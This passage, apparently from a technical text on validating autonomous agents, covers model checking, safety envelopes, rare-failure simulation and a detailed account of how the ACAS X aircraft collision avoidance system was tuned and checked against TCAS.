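The theorem still allows proofs about particular agents. Jilk's simplest example is an agent that never acts and therefore never does anything wrong. For more capable agents, developers would have to construct a proof by hand and repeat the work whenever they changed the program. To reduce this work, Jilk suggests a separate "governor" that examines each action the agent proposes and replaces any that would break the rules. Developers could verify the governor once and then change the agent without repeating the proof, as long as the rules also prevented the agent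 from tampering with the governor.

Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory, so it does not apply to a finite model. To find out whether an agent can reach a forbidden state, a checker starts from the initial state, adds every state the agent could reach next, and repeats until it finds nothing new. The boat's model has 157,072 states, so the search must end within that many rounds. To calculate probabilities, the checker solves a finite set of equations. Jilk's agents are different because they can respond to histories of any length.

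Every real computer has finite memory, but checking every possible state is still impractical, because a single kilobyte can be in about $10^{2466}$ states. Designers can make the check practical by using a much smaller model, but searching that model cannot show whether it leaves out something important. If a robot's reward depended on its complete record, the number of states would again have no limit, because the record grows with every delivery. Its designers would have to limit either how much of the record the robot used or how many deliveries they checked.

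Jilk also argues that validating a standard is harder than verifying an agent against it, because validation requires predicting the physical consequences of actions, and no model of the world is complete. Jilk concludes that people should stop talking about certainty in connection with general artificial intelligence. That conclusion does not follow for a robot with two routes, because its designers can list its states. They have the narrower problem of checking that their list and figures are right.

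### Agents that make new policies as they run

A designer can inspect a finished policy in advance, but some agents work out what to do only after they receive a goal. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes agents built on large language models, which combine tools in ways their designers did not list. The designers must then verify a policy generator, the part of the agent that produces its policies.

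One of several standards Foster describes for such agents is a safety envelope, a set of acceptable states $S_{\text{safe}}$. The agent satisfies it if every state it could reach, under any policy it might generate, is in the set. For an agent confined to the actions of a small MDP, a model checker can prove this by searching every state that any choice of actions could reach. For an open-ended generator, Foster thinks a direct proof may be intractable or achievable only vacuously.

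An envelope can be so strict that only a robot that makes no deliveries can satisfy it. If the hospital robot's envelope excludes every state in which it has startled a patient, the robot has to stay in the pharmacy, because every delivery carries some risk of startling someone. An envelope works better for things the robot controls, such as its speed near a door. For outcomes it doesn't fully control, the ward can set limits on probability instead.

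Foster recommends enforcing the important limits outside the generator, with a small, trusted mechanism that blocks any unsafe action the generator proposes. This closely resembles Jilk's governor, and in both cases the designers need to verify only the small mechanism. Like Icarus's rules about permitted actions, the mechanism can act only on what it perceives. A speed limiter needs only a working speedometer, but a mechanism that blocked the robot from occupied corridors would fail beside the cupboard.

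An agent can stay inside its envelope and still be useless, so Foster adds standards of performance. Regret is the difference between the value of the best policy with full information and the value of the agent's policy. A satisficing criterion, named after Herbert Simon's idea of seeking a good-enough result, sets a threshold that the agent must exceed given its limited resources. A robot with a perfect sensor averaged −2 per run, and the robot with the corridor sensor averaged −3.4, so its regret is 1.4. If the ward would accept anything better than −3.5, the robot with the corridor sensor passes and the robot with no sensor, at −4, fails. A satisficing criterion probably suits most users better, because they don't need to know what a perfectly informed robot would have achieved.

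### Estimating performance by simulation

When a model has too many states to search or includes continuous quantities such as speed, designers usually turn to simulation. They can also use both simulation and formal proof on one agent, as engineers did with the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. In *Algorithms for Validation*, Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues treat simulation, formal proof and runtime monitoring as parts of one subject.

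The textbook chapter *Policy Validation* begins with performance metrics. A metric assigns a number to each simulated run $\tau$, and its value for a policy is the average over all the runs that the policy might produce:

$$f(\pi)=E_{\tau}\,[\,f_{\text{run}}(\tau)\,]$$

If $f_{\text{run}}$ is 1 for a run that ends in a collision and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of a collision. The designers can take $f_{\text{run}}$ directly from the users' criteria, even if it differs from the quantity they maximised. They can also measure more than the average over all runs. For example, a ward that worries about late medicine might want to know the average time of the slowest 5% of deliveries.

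The chapter's example is a simplified system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches head-on. The chapter compares the optimal policy for a simple reward with a rule that gives advice whenever the aircraft are within 50 metres vertically and 30 seconds of meeting. In 10,000 simulated encounters, the optimal policy was much safer than the rule and gave advice about as often.

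The size of the safety improvement was harder to estimate, because the optimal policy led to only three collisions in 10,000 runs. The estimated collision probability is 0.0003, with a standard error of 0.00017. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range from −0.00004 to 0.00064, which includes impossible negative probabilities. The same runs gave a good estimate of how often the system issued advice, because it did so frequently.

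### Rare failures

For a small probability $p$ and $n$ independent runs, the relative error, which is the standard error divided by the probability itself, is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, the precision depends on how many failures the designers see. Three failures give a relative error of 58%, ten give 32%, and 100 give 10%. If a failure happens once in a million runs, the designers need about 100 million runs to see 100 failures, which would take about 28 hours on a simulator that completes 1,000 runs a second. If they only need to show with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below one in a million, about three million runs without a failure are enough.

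Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures common in the simulator and then correcting for this. The designers draw runs from an altered distribution $P'$ instead of the true one, $P$, and give each run the weight $P(\tau)/P'(\tau)$:

$$f(\pi)\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_{\text{run}}(\tau_i)\,\frac{P(\tau_i)}{P'(\tau_i)}$$

Suppose the hospital robot hits someone only if a door swings open as it passes and its sensor cuts out on the same delivery. If these events are independent and each has a probability of 0.001, the probability of a collision is one in a million. The designers raise both probabilities to 0.5 in the simulator, so that a quarter of runs end in a collision. They correct for this by giving each of those runs a weight of $(0.001/0.5)^2$, or four in a million, which brings the average estimate back to one in a million. With $n$ runs, the relative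 error is $\sqrt{3/n}$, so 300 runs give the same precision as 100 million runs at the original probabilities.

This works so well only because the designers knew what caused the collisions. Suppose a wheel fault can also cause one, with a probability of two in a million, and nobody thought to raise its probability in the simulator. The true chance of a collision is then three in a million. But the 300 runs will almost certainly include no wheel fault, so the designers will get an estimate of about one in a million with a reassuringly small margin of error.

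In theory, the best altered distribution produces only failures, each in proportion to its likelihood. But to construct it, the designers would already need to know the probability they are trying to estimate. *Policy Validation* approximates it for a harder version of the aircraft example, in which the aircraft start 20 seconds apart. It calculates the risk of collision from each starting position in a coarse version of the problem and chooses dangerous starting positions more often. This produced 939 collisions, compared with 246 from ordinary sampling in the same number of runs, and its estimate came close to the right answer within 10,000 runs.

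Long runs are harder because a run's weight is a product with one ratio for each altered step. After hundreds of steps, a few runs can outweigh all the others and make the estimate unstable. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, say that existing methods do not scale to long sequences of decisions with many states. They propose an algorithm that makes the altered distribution depend on the current state and adapts it while learning. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, recommends finding the region where failures are likely before targeting it and certifying a probability. In the hospital example, the designers could discover the wheel fault during that first step.

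### When the simulator's model is wrong

Even an estimate with no sampling error applies only to the simulator's model, so designers also test the policy in models other than the one they used to compute it. *Policy Validation* describes a policy computed for an aircraft that can change its vertical speed by 1 metre per second every second. If the real aircraft can manage only a quarter of that, it takes longer to get out of the way, and the policy performs badly from some starting positions. If it can manage 1.25 metres per second every second, the policy is slightly safer than expected. A similar test for the hospital robot would repeat the ten-delivery calculation for every plausible chance of startling a patient and check whether those chances include 0.0051, where the robot begins to break the limit.

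The chapter advises computing policies from fairly simple models and testing them in models as detailed as the designers can justify. A policy computed from a complicated model may exploit details that are not true of the real world. Stress tests also include conditions that may be physically impossible, to find out what sort of situation would make the agent fail.

If a policy turns out to be too sensitive, designers can compute a more cautious one. Robust dynamic programming uses several models at once and, in each state, chooses the action whose worst result across the models is best:

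$$V_{k+1}(s)=\max_a\,\min_i\Big[R_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,V_k(s')\Big]$$

In the example of the robot with two routes, suppose the ward's $w$ is 40 and the chance of startling someone on the short route is either 0.05 or 0.10. The short route scores −4 or −6, and the long route always scores −5, so the robust choice is the long route. If the true chance is 0.05, this choice loses the ward the equivalent of one minute on every delivery. The method also doesn't account for how likely each model is, so the designers must decide which models are plausible enough to include.

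### Showing users the trade-offs

Designers often have to balance safety against efficiency. In the aircraft example, pilots want few collisions and few changes in the system's advice. *Policy Validation* assigns a penalty of $\theta$ to a collision and $1-\theta$ to a change of advice, computes the best policy for each of many values of $\theta$, and plots collisions against changes of advice. At any level of safety, these policies change their advice less often than the simple rule does. Users can choose the result they prefer from the curve without specifying a weight.

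A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. Designers can usually discard policies that aren't. But varying a weight may not find every Pareto optimal policy. For example, it would miss the hospital robot's slow run along the short corridor, which is Pareto optimal although no value of $w$ makes it the best choice.

A robot could instead choose at random, taking the fast run 40% of the time and the long route otherwise. It would startle people at the same rate as the slow run, 0.02, and take 3.8 minutes on average instead of 4.2. But 60% of deliveries would take 5 minutes, which is over the ward's maximum of 4.5 for every delivery. Designers who want to find policies like the slow run have to include the users' limits in the search.

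### Searching for the likeliest failure

Designers can also search for failures directly by imagining an adversary who controls everything the agent doesn't. After each of the agent's actions, the adversary picks the next state. If the adversary could pick anything at all, the search would produce absurd accidents, so the designers reward likely events as well as bad results. To find the single most probable failure, they look for the run that ends in failure with the highest value of

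$$\sum_t \log P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,\pi(s_t))$$

The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so the run with the highest total is the most likely. Because the policy is fixed and the adversary chooses each next state directly, finding that run is an ordinary search for the best path. When the model is too large to search completely, *Policy Validation* suggests approximate methods that guide the search towards a collision by giving partial credit for near misses.

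In the hospital example, a complete search would find the wheel fault (two in a million) before the combination of door and sensor (one in a million). The designers could then raise the probability of both in their importance sampling and get a correct estimate. The search alone does not give them the overall probability of failure. Ten thousand different accidents, each with a probability of one in a billion, would together be five times as likely as the wheel fault, but the search would still find the wheel fault before any of them.

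People can replay the most likely failure and judge whether it is a serious concern. If the failure is extremely implausible, they have some reason to trust the policy, at least within that model. Otherwise, the chapter suggests giving the agent more actions, changing its reward, improving the equipment so its actions work better, computing the policy more accurately, or, as the last option, not deploying the system. Each fix addresses a different fault, and the replay may help show which one is needed. If a robot brakes as soon as a door opens and still hits someone, a larger penalty for collisions may not help much, because the robot is already doing all it can at that point.

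## How was an aircraft collision avoidance system checked against its users' criteria?

ACAS X is a decision-theoretic system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes dangerously close. Its developers intended it to replace the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide must carry. Regulators wanted few collisions, air traffic controllers wanted few interruptions to planned traffic, and pilots wanted advice they could trust. The developers could not write all these criteria into a cost function at the outset, so they repeatedly adjusted the costs and compared the resulting behaviour with separate measures of the criteria.

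### Why TCAS was hard to revise

TCAS gives pilots a traffic alert when another aircraft comes near and, if the danger grows, a resolution advisory such as "climb" or "do not descend". To choose an advisory, it extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and assumes the pilot will respond after exactly five seconds. It then picks the direction that gives more separation, and the lowest vertical speed that gives enough. Engineers added many rules over several decades to allow for noisy sensors and unexpected behaviour.

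*Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010) reports that the justification for some of these rules had been lost, and that an attempt to correct one fault had unforeseen effects elsewhere in the logic. Version 7.1, a revision with only a few changes, took nearly six years to develop and validate, according to *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013).

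The rules also failed in situations their writers had not foreseen. In 2002, over Überlingen, Germany, TCAS advised one crew to climb and another to descend. The first crew instead followed a controller's instruction to descend, and the aircraft collided. TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing the second crew's advisory, but its rules didn't allow this. Engineers later corrected that fault.

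A more common complaint was that TCAS gave advisories when nothing was wrong. More than 80% of its recorded advisories in the US came during normal procedures, and about half of all advisories came when pilots were deliberately keeping 500 feet above or below another aircraft by sight. Pilots landing on parallel runways often switched the advisories off, as Smith (2013) explains in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling*. Needless alerts can therefore reduce safety, because crews who switch off the advisories lose the protection they provide.

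### A table of costs

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X in 2009, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led much of the work. Instead of writing rules, the developers described an encounter between two aircraft as an MDP and had a computer work out the best advisory for every state. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, reconstructed an early published version with these state variables:

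| State variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Height difference between the aircraft | −1,000 to 1,000 feet |
| Own vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −2,500 to 2,500 feet per minute |
| Latest advisory | none, or one of six |
| Pilot's response | following the advisory or not |
| Time until the aircraft meet horizontally | up to 40 seconds |

The six advisories are to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, to climb or descend at that rate with a sharper acceleration, and to climb or descend at 2,500 feet per minute. With 21 values for each of the first three variables, 13 combinations of advisory and response, and 40 seconds, the model has 4,815,720 states.

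In the model, the pilot has a one-in-six chance each second of starting to follow a first advisory. About half of pilots respond within four seconds, but 16% still haven't responded after ten. For the stronger advisories, the chance is one in five. The aircraft's vertical speed varies at random until the pilot responds, and the other aircraft's varies at random throughout.

The cost function charges for a near collision, for a new alert, for strengthening an advisory and for reversing its direction. It gives a small reward for ending an alert. Write $c(s,a)$ for the immediate cost of advisory $a$ in state $s$, and $C_t(s,a)$ for the total expected cost with $t$ seconds left. Then

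$$C_t(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}C_{t-1}(s',a')$$

At $t=0$, the cost is that of a near collision if the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically, and zero otherwise. The computer starts from these costs and works backwards one second at a time. This is value iteration with costs in place of rewards, a fixed end time and no discount.

Suppose a near collision costs 1 and an alert costs 0.01. If no further advisory will follow, an alert is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a near collision by more than one percentage point. Raising the alert cost to 0.015 raises that threshold to 1.5 points. The developers could therefore change the advisory in thousands of states by changing a few costs, without rewriting any rules.

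For one version of ACAS X, the calculation took about ten minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, 2012). The aircraft carries this table. Once a second, the system updates its belief state for the positions and speeds of both aircraft, averages the table's costs over the possible states, and selects the advisory with the lowest average.

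Some of the results surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. For example, when two aircraft approach each other in level flight at nearly the same height, ACAS X waits before giving any advice. One aircraft will probably drift up or down, and early advice to climb or descend might have to be reversed a few seconds later.

### Criteria outside the cost function

Holland and colleagues grouped the users' criteria under safety, operational suitability and pilot acceptability:

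| Criterion | Main measures |
|---|---|
| Safety | Risk ratio: the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it |
| Operational suitability | Alerts during normal procedures, and advisories that require a large change of vertical speed |
| Pilot acceptability | Advisories that reverse direction, and advisories to cross the other aircraft's altitude |

For these measures, a near collision means that the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

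The cost function includes some of the same events, but it penalizes them second by second in a simplified encounter. The users' criteria concern rates across real traffic, which includes landing patterns, controllers' instructions and pilots who intend to level off. A cost for each reversal discourages reversals in the model but doesn't determine how many will happen over New York. Some criteria had no counterpart in the cost function. For example, a pilot who is about to level off will hardly mind an advisory to do so, but an early cost function did not distinguish advisories by how much they changed the aircraft's current vertical speed.

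The developers therefore used the costs as adjustable settings and did not try to measure how bad each event was. This resembles the trial-and-error reward design that Knox and colleagues criticise, but the developers judged each version by measures outside the cost function. They required ACAS X to do at least as well as TCAS on every measure, which gave them a set of thresholds without anyone having to say how many needless alerts were acceptable to prevent one near collision.

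### Nine rounds of tuning

The tuning that Holland and colleagues describe took nine rounds over fifteen months. In each round, the team computed a table, ran ACAS X and TCAS on the same encounters, and listed the areas where ACAS X fell short. The team then ranked these areas and changed the costs that seemed responsible, sometimes adding a new one.

To estimate safety, the team generated millions of encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data, and used a European model as a further check. To assess operational suitability, it replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy areas around airports. It also built small models of particular procedures, tried versions of the system in a flight simulator, and examined hundreds of encounters individually.

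The first version had nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter, it reversed its advice ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for any further reversal infinite. This in effect replaced a trade-off with a rule against further reversals.

The team also wrote a criterion for judging the remaining reversals. A reversal was acceptable only if the other aircraft had manoeuvred after the first advisory and made that advisory unsafe. Otherwise, the system should have chosen a better first advisory. This criterion depends on the history of the encounter, and the team applied it by examining many cases by hand.

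Another problem was that the first three versions told pilots to climb or descend more often than TCAS did, although they alerted less often overall. The team raised the general penalty for alerting and added a penalty that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. Later versions replaced many of the instructions to climb or descend with advice to level off or limit vertical speed.

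| Measure | First version compared with TCAS | Ninth version compared with TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | substantially lower | 59% lower |
| All advisories | fewer | 50% or 59% fewer |
| Climb and descend advisories | more | 28% fewer |
| Reversals | nearly five times as many | 65% or 68% fewer |
| Altitude crossings | 54% more | 53% fewer |

Where the table gives two figures, Holland and colleagues report each in a different place. ACAS X still did not match TCAS on one measure, because it strengthened its advisories 6% more often. The developers accepted this because the system now tried the gentlest safe advisory first and strengthened it only if necessary, whereas TCAS often started with a disruptive advisory and weakened it later. They therefore used judgement in applying their rule about matching TCAS on every measure.

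The risk ratio fell from 3.60% with TCAS to 1.48% with ACAS X. For every 1,000 near collisions that would happen with no system, there would be 36 with TCAS and 15 with ACAS X. TCAS would itself cause 16 of the 36 by sending a pilot the wrong way, and ACAS X would cause about 8 of the 15. The developers gave more attention to near collisions the system caused than to those it failed to prevent, because passengers might not see the two as equal, even though they count equally in the risk ratio.

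The simulations are good evidence that the tuning worked, but the reduction in alerts may look larger than it is. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the recorded encounters were ones in which TCAS had issued an alert, so they excluded any in which only ACAS X would have alerted. A fairer comparison would include encounters that set off either system. The team also reported results on the same encounter sets it had used to guide the tuning, but this probably matters less because there were so many encounters and relatively few costs to adjust.

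### Tuning for parallel runways

Parallel approaches were a particular problem for ACAS X, because two aircraft heading for neighbouring runways can look very much as if they are heading for each other. In an earlier evaluation, ACAS X issued 10,363 advisories in such encounters, compared with 7,580 for TCAS, because the model used to compute its table did not represent them.

Smith tuned a separate version, ACAS Xo, for runways 3,000 feet apart. Each trial setting of the parameters had to run through 100,000 simulated encounters, so Smith could not try them all. Surrogate modelling reduces the number of trials by fitting a cheap statistical model to the results so far and using it to choose the next trial. The method needs a single score to minimise, and Smith used

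$$0.95\times(\text{risk ratio})+0.05\times(\text{needless alert rate})$$

Smith chose eight of the system's 46 design parameters as likely to matter, tested how strongly each affected the results, and kept five. These included the cost of alerting and the distances that the system treats as a conflict. Forty well-spread settings provided the first data. The surrogate, a Kriging model, then predicted a score $\hat y$ for each untried setting, with a standard error $\hat s$. If $y_{\min}$ is the best score so far and $z=(y_{\min}-\hat y)/\hat s$, the expected improvement from trying a setting is

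$$E[I]=(y_{\min}-\hat y)\,\Phi(z)+\hat s\,\varphi(z)$$

where $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ are the cumulative probability and density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the best score so far is 0.0080. A setting with a predicted score of 0.0078 and an error of 0.0001 has an expected improvement of 0.0002. A setting with a worse prediction of 0.0085 but an error of 0.002 has an expected improvement of about 0.0006, so the search tries that one first. In this way it explores uncertain regions as well as refining good settings.

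After 80 further trials, the best setting was the 103rd of the 120. It made alerts 50% more costly than in the standard version and cut the horizontal distance that counts as a conflict by 72%. Smith then compared it with TCAS on the encounters used for tuning and on two sets generated by a separate statistical model:

| Encounter set | System | Near collisions | Needless alert rate | Encounters with a reversal |
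|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for tuning | ACAS Xo | 2 of 1,429 | 12.9% | 236 |
| | TCAS | 7 of 1,429 | 35.8% | 2,283 |
| New, with frequent blunders | ACAS Xo | 1 of 877 | 2.2% | 27 |
| | TCAS | 2 of 877 | 13.3% | 224 |
| New, without major blunders | ACAS Xo | 3 of 156 | 4.2% | 38 |
| | TCAS | 17 of 156 | 18.1% | 925 |

The second number in each "near collisions" entry is how many would have happened without any system. The new sets are better evidence, because the search could not have adapted the settings to them. The difference in needless alerts is large in all three sets. Of the two new sets, only the one without major blunders shows a clear difference in safety. In the other, the systems differ by a single near collision, which could easily be chance.

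How strongly the weights 0.95 and 0.05 favor safety in practice depends on the encounters. In the tuning set, 1,429 of the 100,000 encounters would have ended in a near collision without a system. Preventing one more of these lowers the score as much as avoiding about 1,300 needless alerts. The search therefore preferred the winning setting, which left two near collisions, to one that left only one but gave about 2,400 more needless alerts. The choice mattered little in this case, because both remaining near collisions happened at altitudes too low for the system to issue alerts.

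Smith had deliberately filled the tuning set with blunders. If only one approach in a million would end in a near collision without a system, the same weights would make preventing one worth about 19 million needless alerts. Smith checked the weights by trying several combinations and ranking the results by eye. Someone asked only whether 95% was enough weight for safety could not have known how many needless alerts they were accepting to prevent one near collision.

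For aircraft at the same height, ACAS Xo issues advisories out to 2,125 feet, compared with 1,375 feet for TCAS. This setting suits runways 3,000 feet apart, but would probably cause needless alerts on runways 2,000 feet apart, so using the system there would require tuning it again.

### Asking experts to compare designs

Lepird (2015), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Next-Generation Aircraft Collision Avoidance Software*, addressed how to choose the weights. Experts find it hard to say how many alerts a near collision is worth, but they can say which of two designs' results they prefer. Lepird's program treats each weight as uncertain, starts from the developers' guess, and shifts its estimates towards weights that make the experts' choices likely. It can also pick the pair of designs whose comparison should reduce the uncertainty most. The program allows for mistakes, so its estimates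 remain useful even if a few answers contradict each other.

A small trial used only two criteria, the near-collision rate and the alert rate. The developers initially weighted them 0.99 and 0.01, and fifty rounds of search with these weights produced very safe designs that alerted too often. An expert's comparisons changed the weights to 0.508 and 0.492, and the next fifty rounds found designs closer to what the expert wanted.

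The full application tuned eight costs against twelve measures. Each measure $m$ had a target $m^{*}$, and its utility was

$$u(m)=e^{-(m/m^{*})^2}$$

A measure at half its target scores 0.78, one at its target scores 0.37, and one at twice its target scores 0.02. (Lepird prints the exponent without the minus sign, an omission that would reward worse results.) The total utility is the weighted sum of the twelve scores. After several weeks of search, the developers showed five of the best designs to the FAA, the European air traffic research programme SESAR, potential manufacturers and pilots' associations, and asked which they preferred.

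These groups also commented that measures 3, 4 and 12 needed to improve, and that measures 1 and 2 could get worse if necessary. The program did not use the comments, but it derived weights that agreed with them. The search then continued with the new weights. Some of the results follow, with lower values being better:

| Measure | Weight before | Weight after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
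| 3 | 0.123 | 0.147 | 0.498 | 0.466 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.464 | 0.427 |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.0097 | 0.0129 |
| 11 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.126 | 0.012 |
| 12 | 0.050 | 0.232 | 0.0147 | 0.0143 |

Measures 1 and 2 hardly changed. All three measures the experts had complained about improved, and the project's sponsors were pleased with the best new designs. But the table is weak evidence that the new weights caused the improvement. Measure 12 improved by less than 3% although its weight more than quadrupled, and measure 11 improved tenfold although its weight was halved. Lepird also points out that some improvement was likely anyway, because the later search started where the earlier one had stopped, and that the project lacked the resources and staff for a comparison run with the old weights.

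Lepird withheld the names of the measures because the trade-offs were sensitive. The participating groups presumably knew what they were comparing, but passengers and other outsiders can't tell whether the weights reflect their own priorities. Combining the answers into one set of weights also hides any disagreement between, say, pilots and manufacturers.

### A fault that no setting could fix

Lepird did not use weights for the traffic alerts that come before an advisory. Pilots want few of these alerts, but they also dislike surprise advisories, which arrive with less than six seconds of warning. The simulation assumed that pilots do not manoeuvre in response to traffic alerts, so the alert settings did not affect the aircraft's paths. Lepird could therefore record 100,000 encounters once and test each new setting on the recording in under two seconds, which was fast enough for a genetic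 algorithm to map the whole range of Pareto optimal settings.

None of them matched TCAS. With the same number of traffic alerts, ACAS X would have issued about three times as many surprise advisories. A plot of the system's behaviour showed why. ACAS X issued a traffic alert only if giving no advisory scored poorly and some advisory scored nearly as well. When two aircraft approached at the same height, giving no advisory scored poorly, but the system was still waiting to choose which way to send the pilot, so no single advisory scored well yet. The pilot therefore got no warning even though an advisory was almost certain to follow.

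Lepird changed the "and" to "or", ran the search again, and gave the results to FAA experts, who chose the balance they preferred:

| Measure | TCAS | ACAS X after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic alerts | 1,224 | 1,056 |
| Surprise advisories | 13 | 13 |
| Alerts that stop and start again | 31 | 11 |
| Average duration in seconds | 24.3 | 22.9 |

The developers mapped the whole range of settings and found that every one fell short of TCAS, so they looked for a cause other than the settings. With a single weighted score, they might have kept adjusting the settings without learning that the rule was at fault.

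### What formal analysis found

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou applied probabilistic model checking to their reconstruction of the early version. From the worst starting state, the probability of a near collision was 0.00069. If the pilot always followed advisories immediately, it fell to 0.000000023, about 30,000 times lower. Most of the remaining danger therefore came from slow or absent responses, so the figures for how pilots respond need more careful measurement than almost anything else in the model.

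Von Essen and Giannakopoulou also found states in which a near collision was likely and the system gave no advisory. When the aircraft were flying level and within 100 feet of each other in altitude, this happened during roughly the last 12 seconds before they met. The probability of reaching such a state was at most 0.3% from any starting state. The researchers attribute the lack of an advisory to the costs, and note that it could mislead a pilot.

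Another finding was that advisories could stop and then start again. In one example, the system advised a climb, cancelled it, and a second later advised a descent, although the pilot had followed every instruction immediately. The cost function may have encouraged this. If a direct reversal costs 10, a new alert costs 5 and ending an alert earns 1, then cancelling the climb and starting a descent costs only 4. Pilots would find this sequence at least as confusing as a direct reversal. The early version stored only the latest advisory, so once it had cancelled the climb it had no record of it. To penalise the whole sequence, the designers would have to add earlier advisories to the state, as Boutilier and colleagues added the waiting time of the mail.

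A more accurate calculation could also make the system less safe. When von Essen and Giannakopoulou kept the same costs but divided heights and speeds more finely, the new tables gave fewer alerts and led to more near collisions. The finer tables did better on the cost function because they gave fewer alerts. The costs had produced an acceptable balance between alerts and near collisions only with the coarser grid. Developers who improve the model therefore have to check the system against the users' criteria again, even if nobody's preferences have changed.

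They responded by searching for costs that would meet targets on every measure at once. At the chosen level of detail, the method either finds a table that meets the targets or proves that none exists. With a finer grid for height, it found tables that gave about 15% fewer near collisions without doing worse on the other measures. When they tested one of these tables on a still finer grid, it remained clearly safer than the original but gave slightly more alerts, so they recommend comparing the final candidates by simulation.

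Other researchers have used theorem proving, which can cover every height and speed without dividing them into steps. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) describe each advisory by the vertical speeds it permits, the pilot's acceleration and the delay before the pilot responds. For "Do not climb", the permitted vertical speeds are zero or below, the acceleration is a quarter of gravity and the delay is five seconds.

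Developers can use such a description to derive the conditions under which an advisory is safe. Suppose two aircraft are level at the same height and need 100 feet of separation, and one receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. If the pilot responds after five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft takes about 3 more seconds to reach that speed, gaining 39 feet, and another 2.5 seconds to gain the remaining 61. The advisory must therefore come at least 10.6 seconds before the aircraft meet. When too little time remains, no advisory will work, so nobody can prove that ACAS X prevents every near collision. A proof can establish where an advisory is safe if the pilot follows it as described, and developers can then look for entries in the table that fall outside those conditions.

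All these analyses depend on a model of how aircraft and pilots behave. The model isn't installed on the aircraft, so a certification process that examines only the installed system never examines it. Comparing ACAS X with TCAS tests the model indirectly, since a bad model would probably produce a bad table. Researchers have since proposed measuring directly how closely the model matches the real world. This would be especially useful if traffic changed, because the table might do well on old recordings and still rest on assumptions that no longer held. Stress testing helps with a different part of the problem by searching for the most likely path to a near collision, as *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* describes.

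### Approval, and what other designers would lack

The developers expected from the start that certification would need a new kind of argument. Engineers can read TCAS's rules, but they may not be able to make sense of a table of millions of numbers. Kochenderfer and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the safety community would have to trust the method that produced the table, in addition to the usual simulations and flight tests.

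The FAA scheduled a first flight test for August 2013, with twelve scenarios based on existing and planned air traffic procedures, plus staged conflicts. Formal work on standards was due to begin that October through RTCA and EUROCAE, whose standards guide the certification of aircraft electronics. The standards work extended well beyond the first version. In October 2021, Adami, Calhoun and colleagues presented *NASA-CAL Analytics ACAS Xr v1 Integration* to an RTCA working group, with simulations of a further variant using passenger and cargo flights of the kind companies plan to operate over cities.

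Few designers could copy the whole process. The early version of ACAS X chose among seven actions, including doing nothing, and planned only 40 seconds ahead, so a desktop computer could evaluate every action in every state. A household robot with hundreds of possible actions and no fixed end to its task would need approximations, and its designers would not have the complete table of results that made the model checking and policy plots possible.

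The developers also had exceptional data. TCAS had been in service for years and its advisories were on record, so the developers could replay real encounters. The hospital robot's designers might have only two weeks of a nurse's notes. They could still tune the robot's rewards against separate measures of what the ward's staff want, but with so few observations they would risk fitting the rewards to chance events.

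ACAS X also had a single regulator that paid for the work, involved pilots, manufacturers and European researchers, and could decide which measures to use. International bodies had already agreed on the risk ratio and on a standard model of how pilots respond. Most designers have to negotiate such definitions with their users first.

The requirement to do at least as well as TCAS, the existing system, was perhaps the greatest advantage. The level of risk under TCAS was already accepted, so nobody had to agree on an acceptable number of collisions. A hospital ward that has never had a robot could use its human porters as the benchmark, but someone would first have to record how long the porters take and how often they startle a patient.

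## How close must the match be before decisions are handed over?

A hospital can reasonably hand deliveries from its porters to an imperfect robot if it expects deliveries to go better on average, by its own standards. Herrmann and colleagues treat deployment as a choice of this kind, in which the user is unsure about three properties of the agent: how accurate its beliefs are, how closely its values match the user's, and its reach, meaning the actions open to it, which affect the problems it will face. An agent with somewhat different values may still be worth using if it knows more than the user or can do more.

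Economists have asked the same question about employees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites Wouter Dessein's 2002 result that delegation is efficient only when the two parties' preferences are close enough. Herrmann and colleagues object that such models assume employers know how far an employee's interests differ from their own, which is unrealistic for AI systems.

### Trusting an agent with any problem

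Take an agent that shares the user's values and differs only in its beliefs. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, work out when a user would do at least as well by leaving every possible decision to such an agent. The user must totally trust it, which means that for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

$$E_{\text{user}}[\,X \mid E_{\text{agent}}(X)\ge t\,]\;\ge\; t$$

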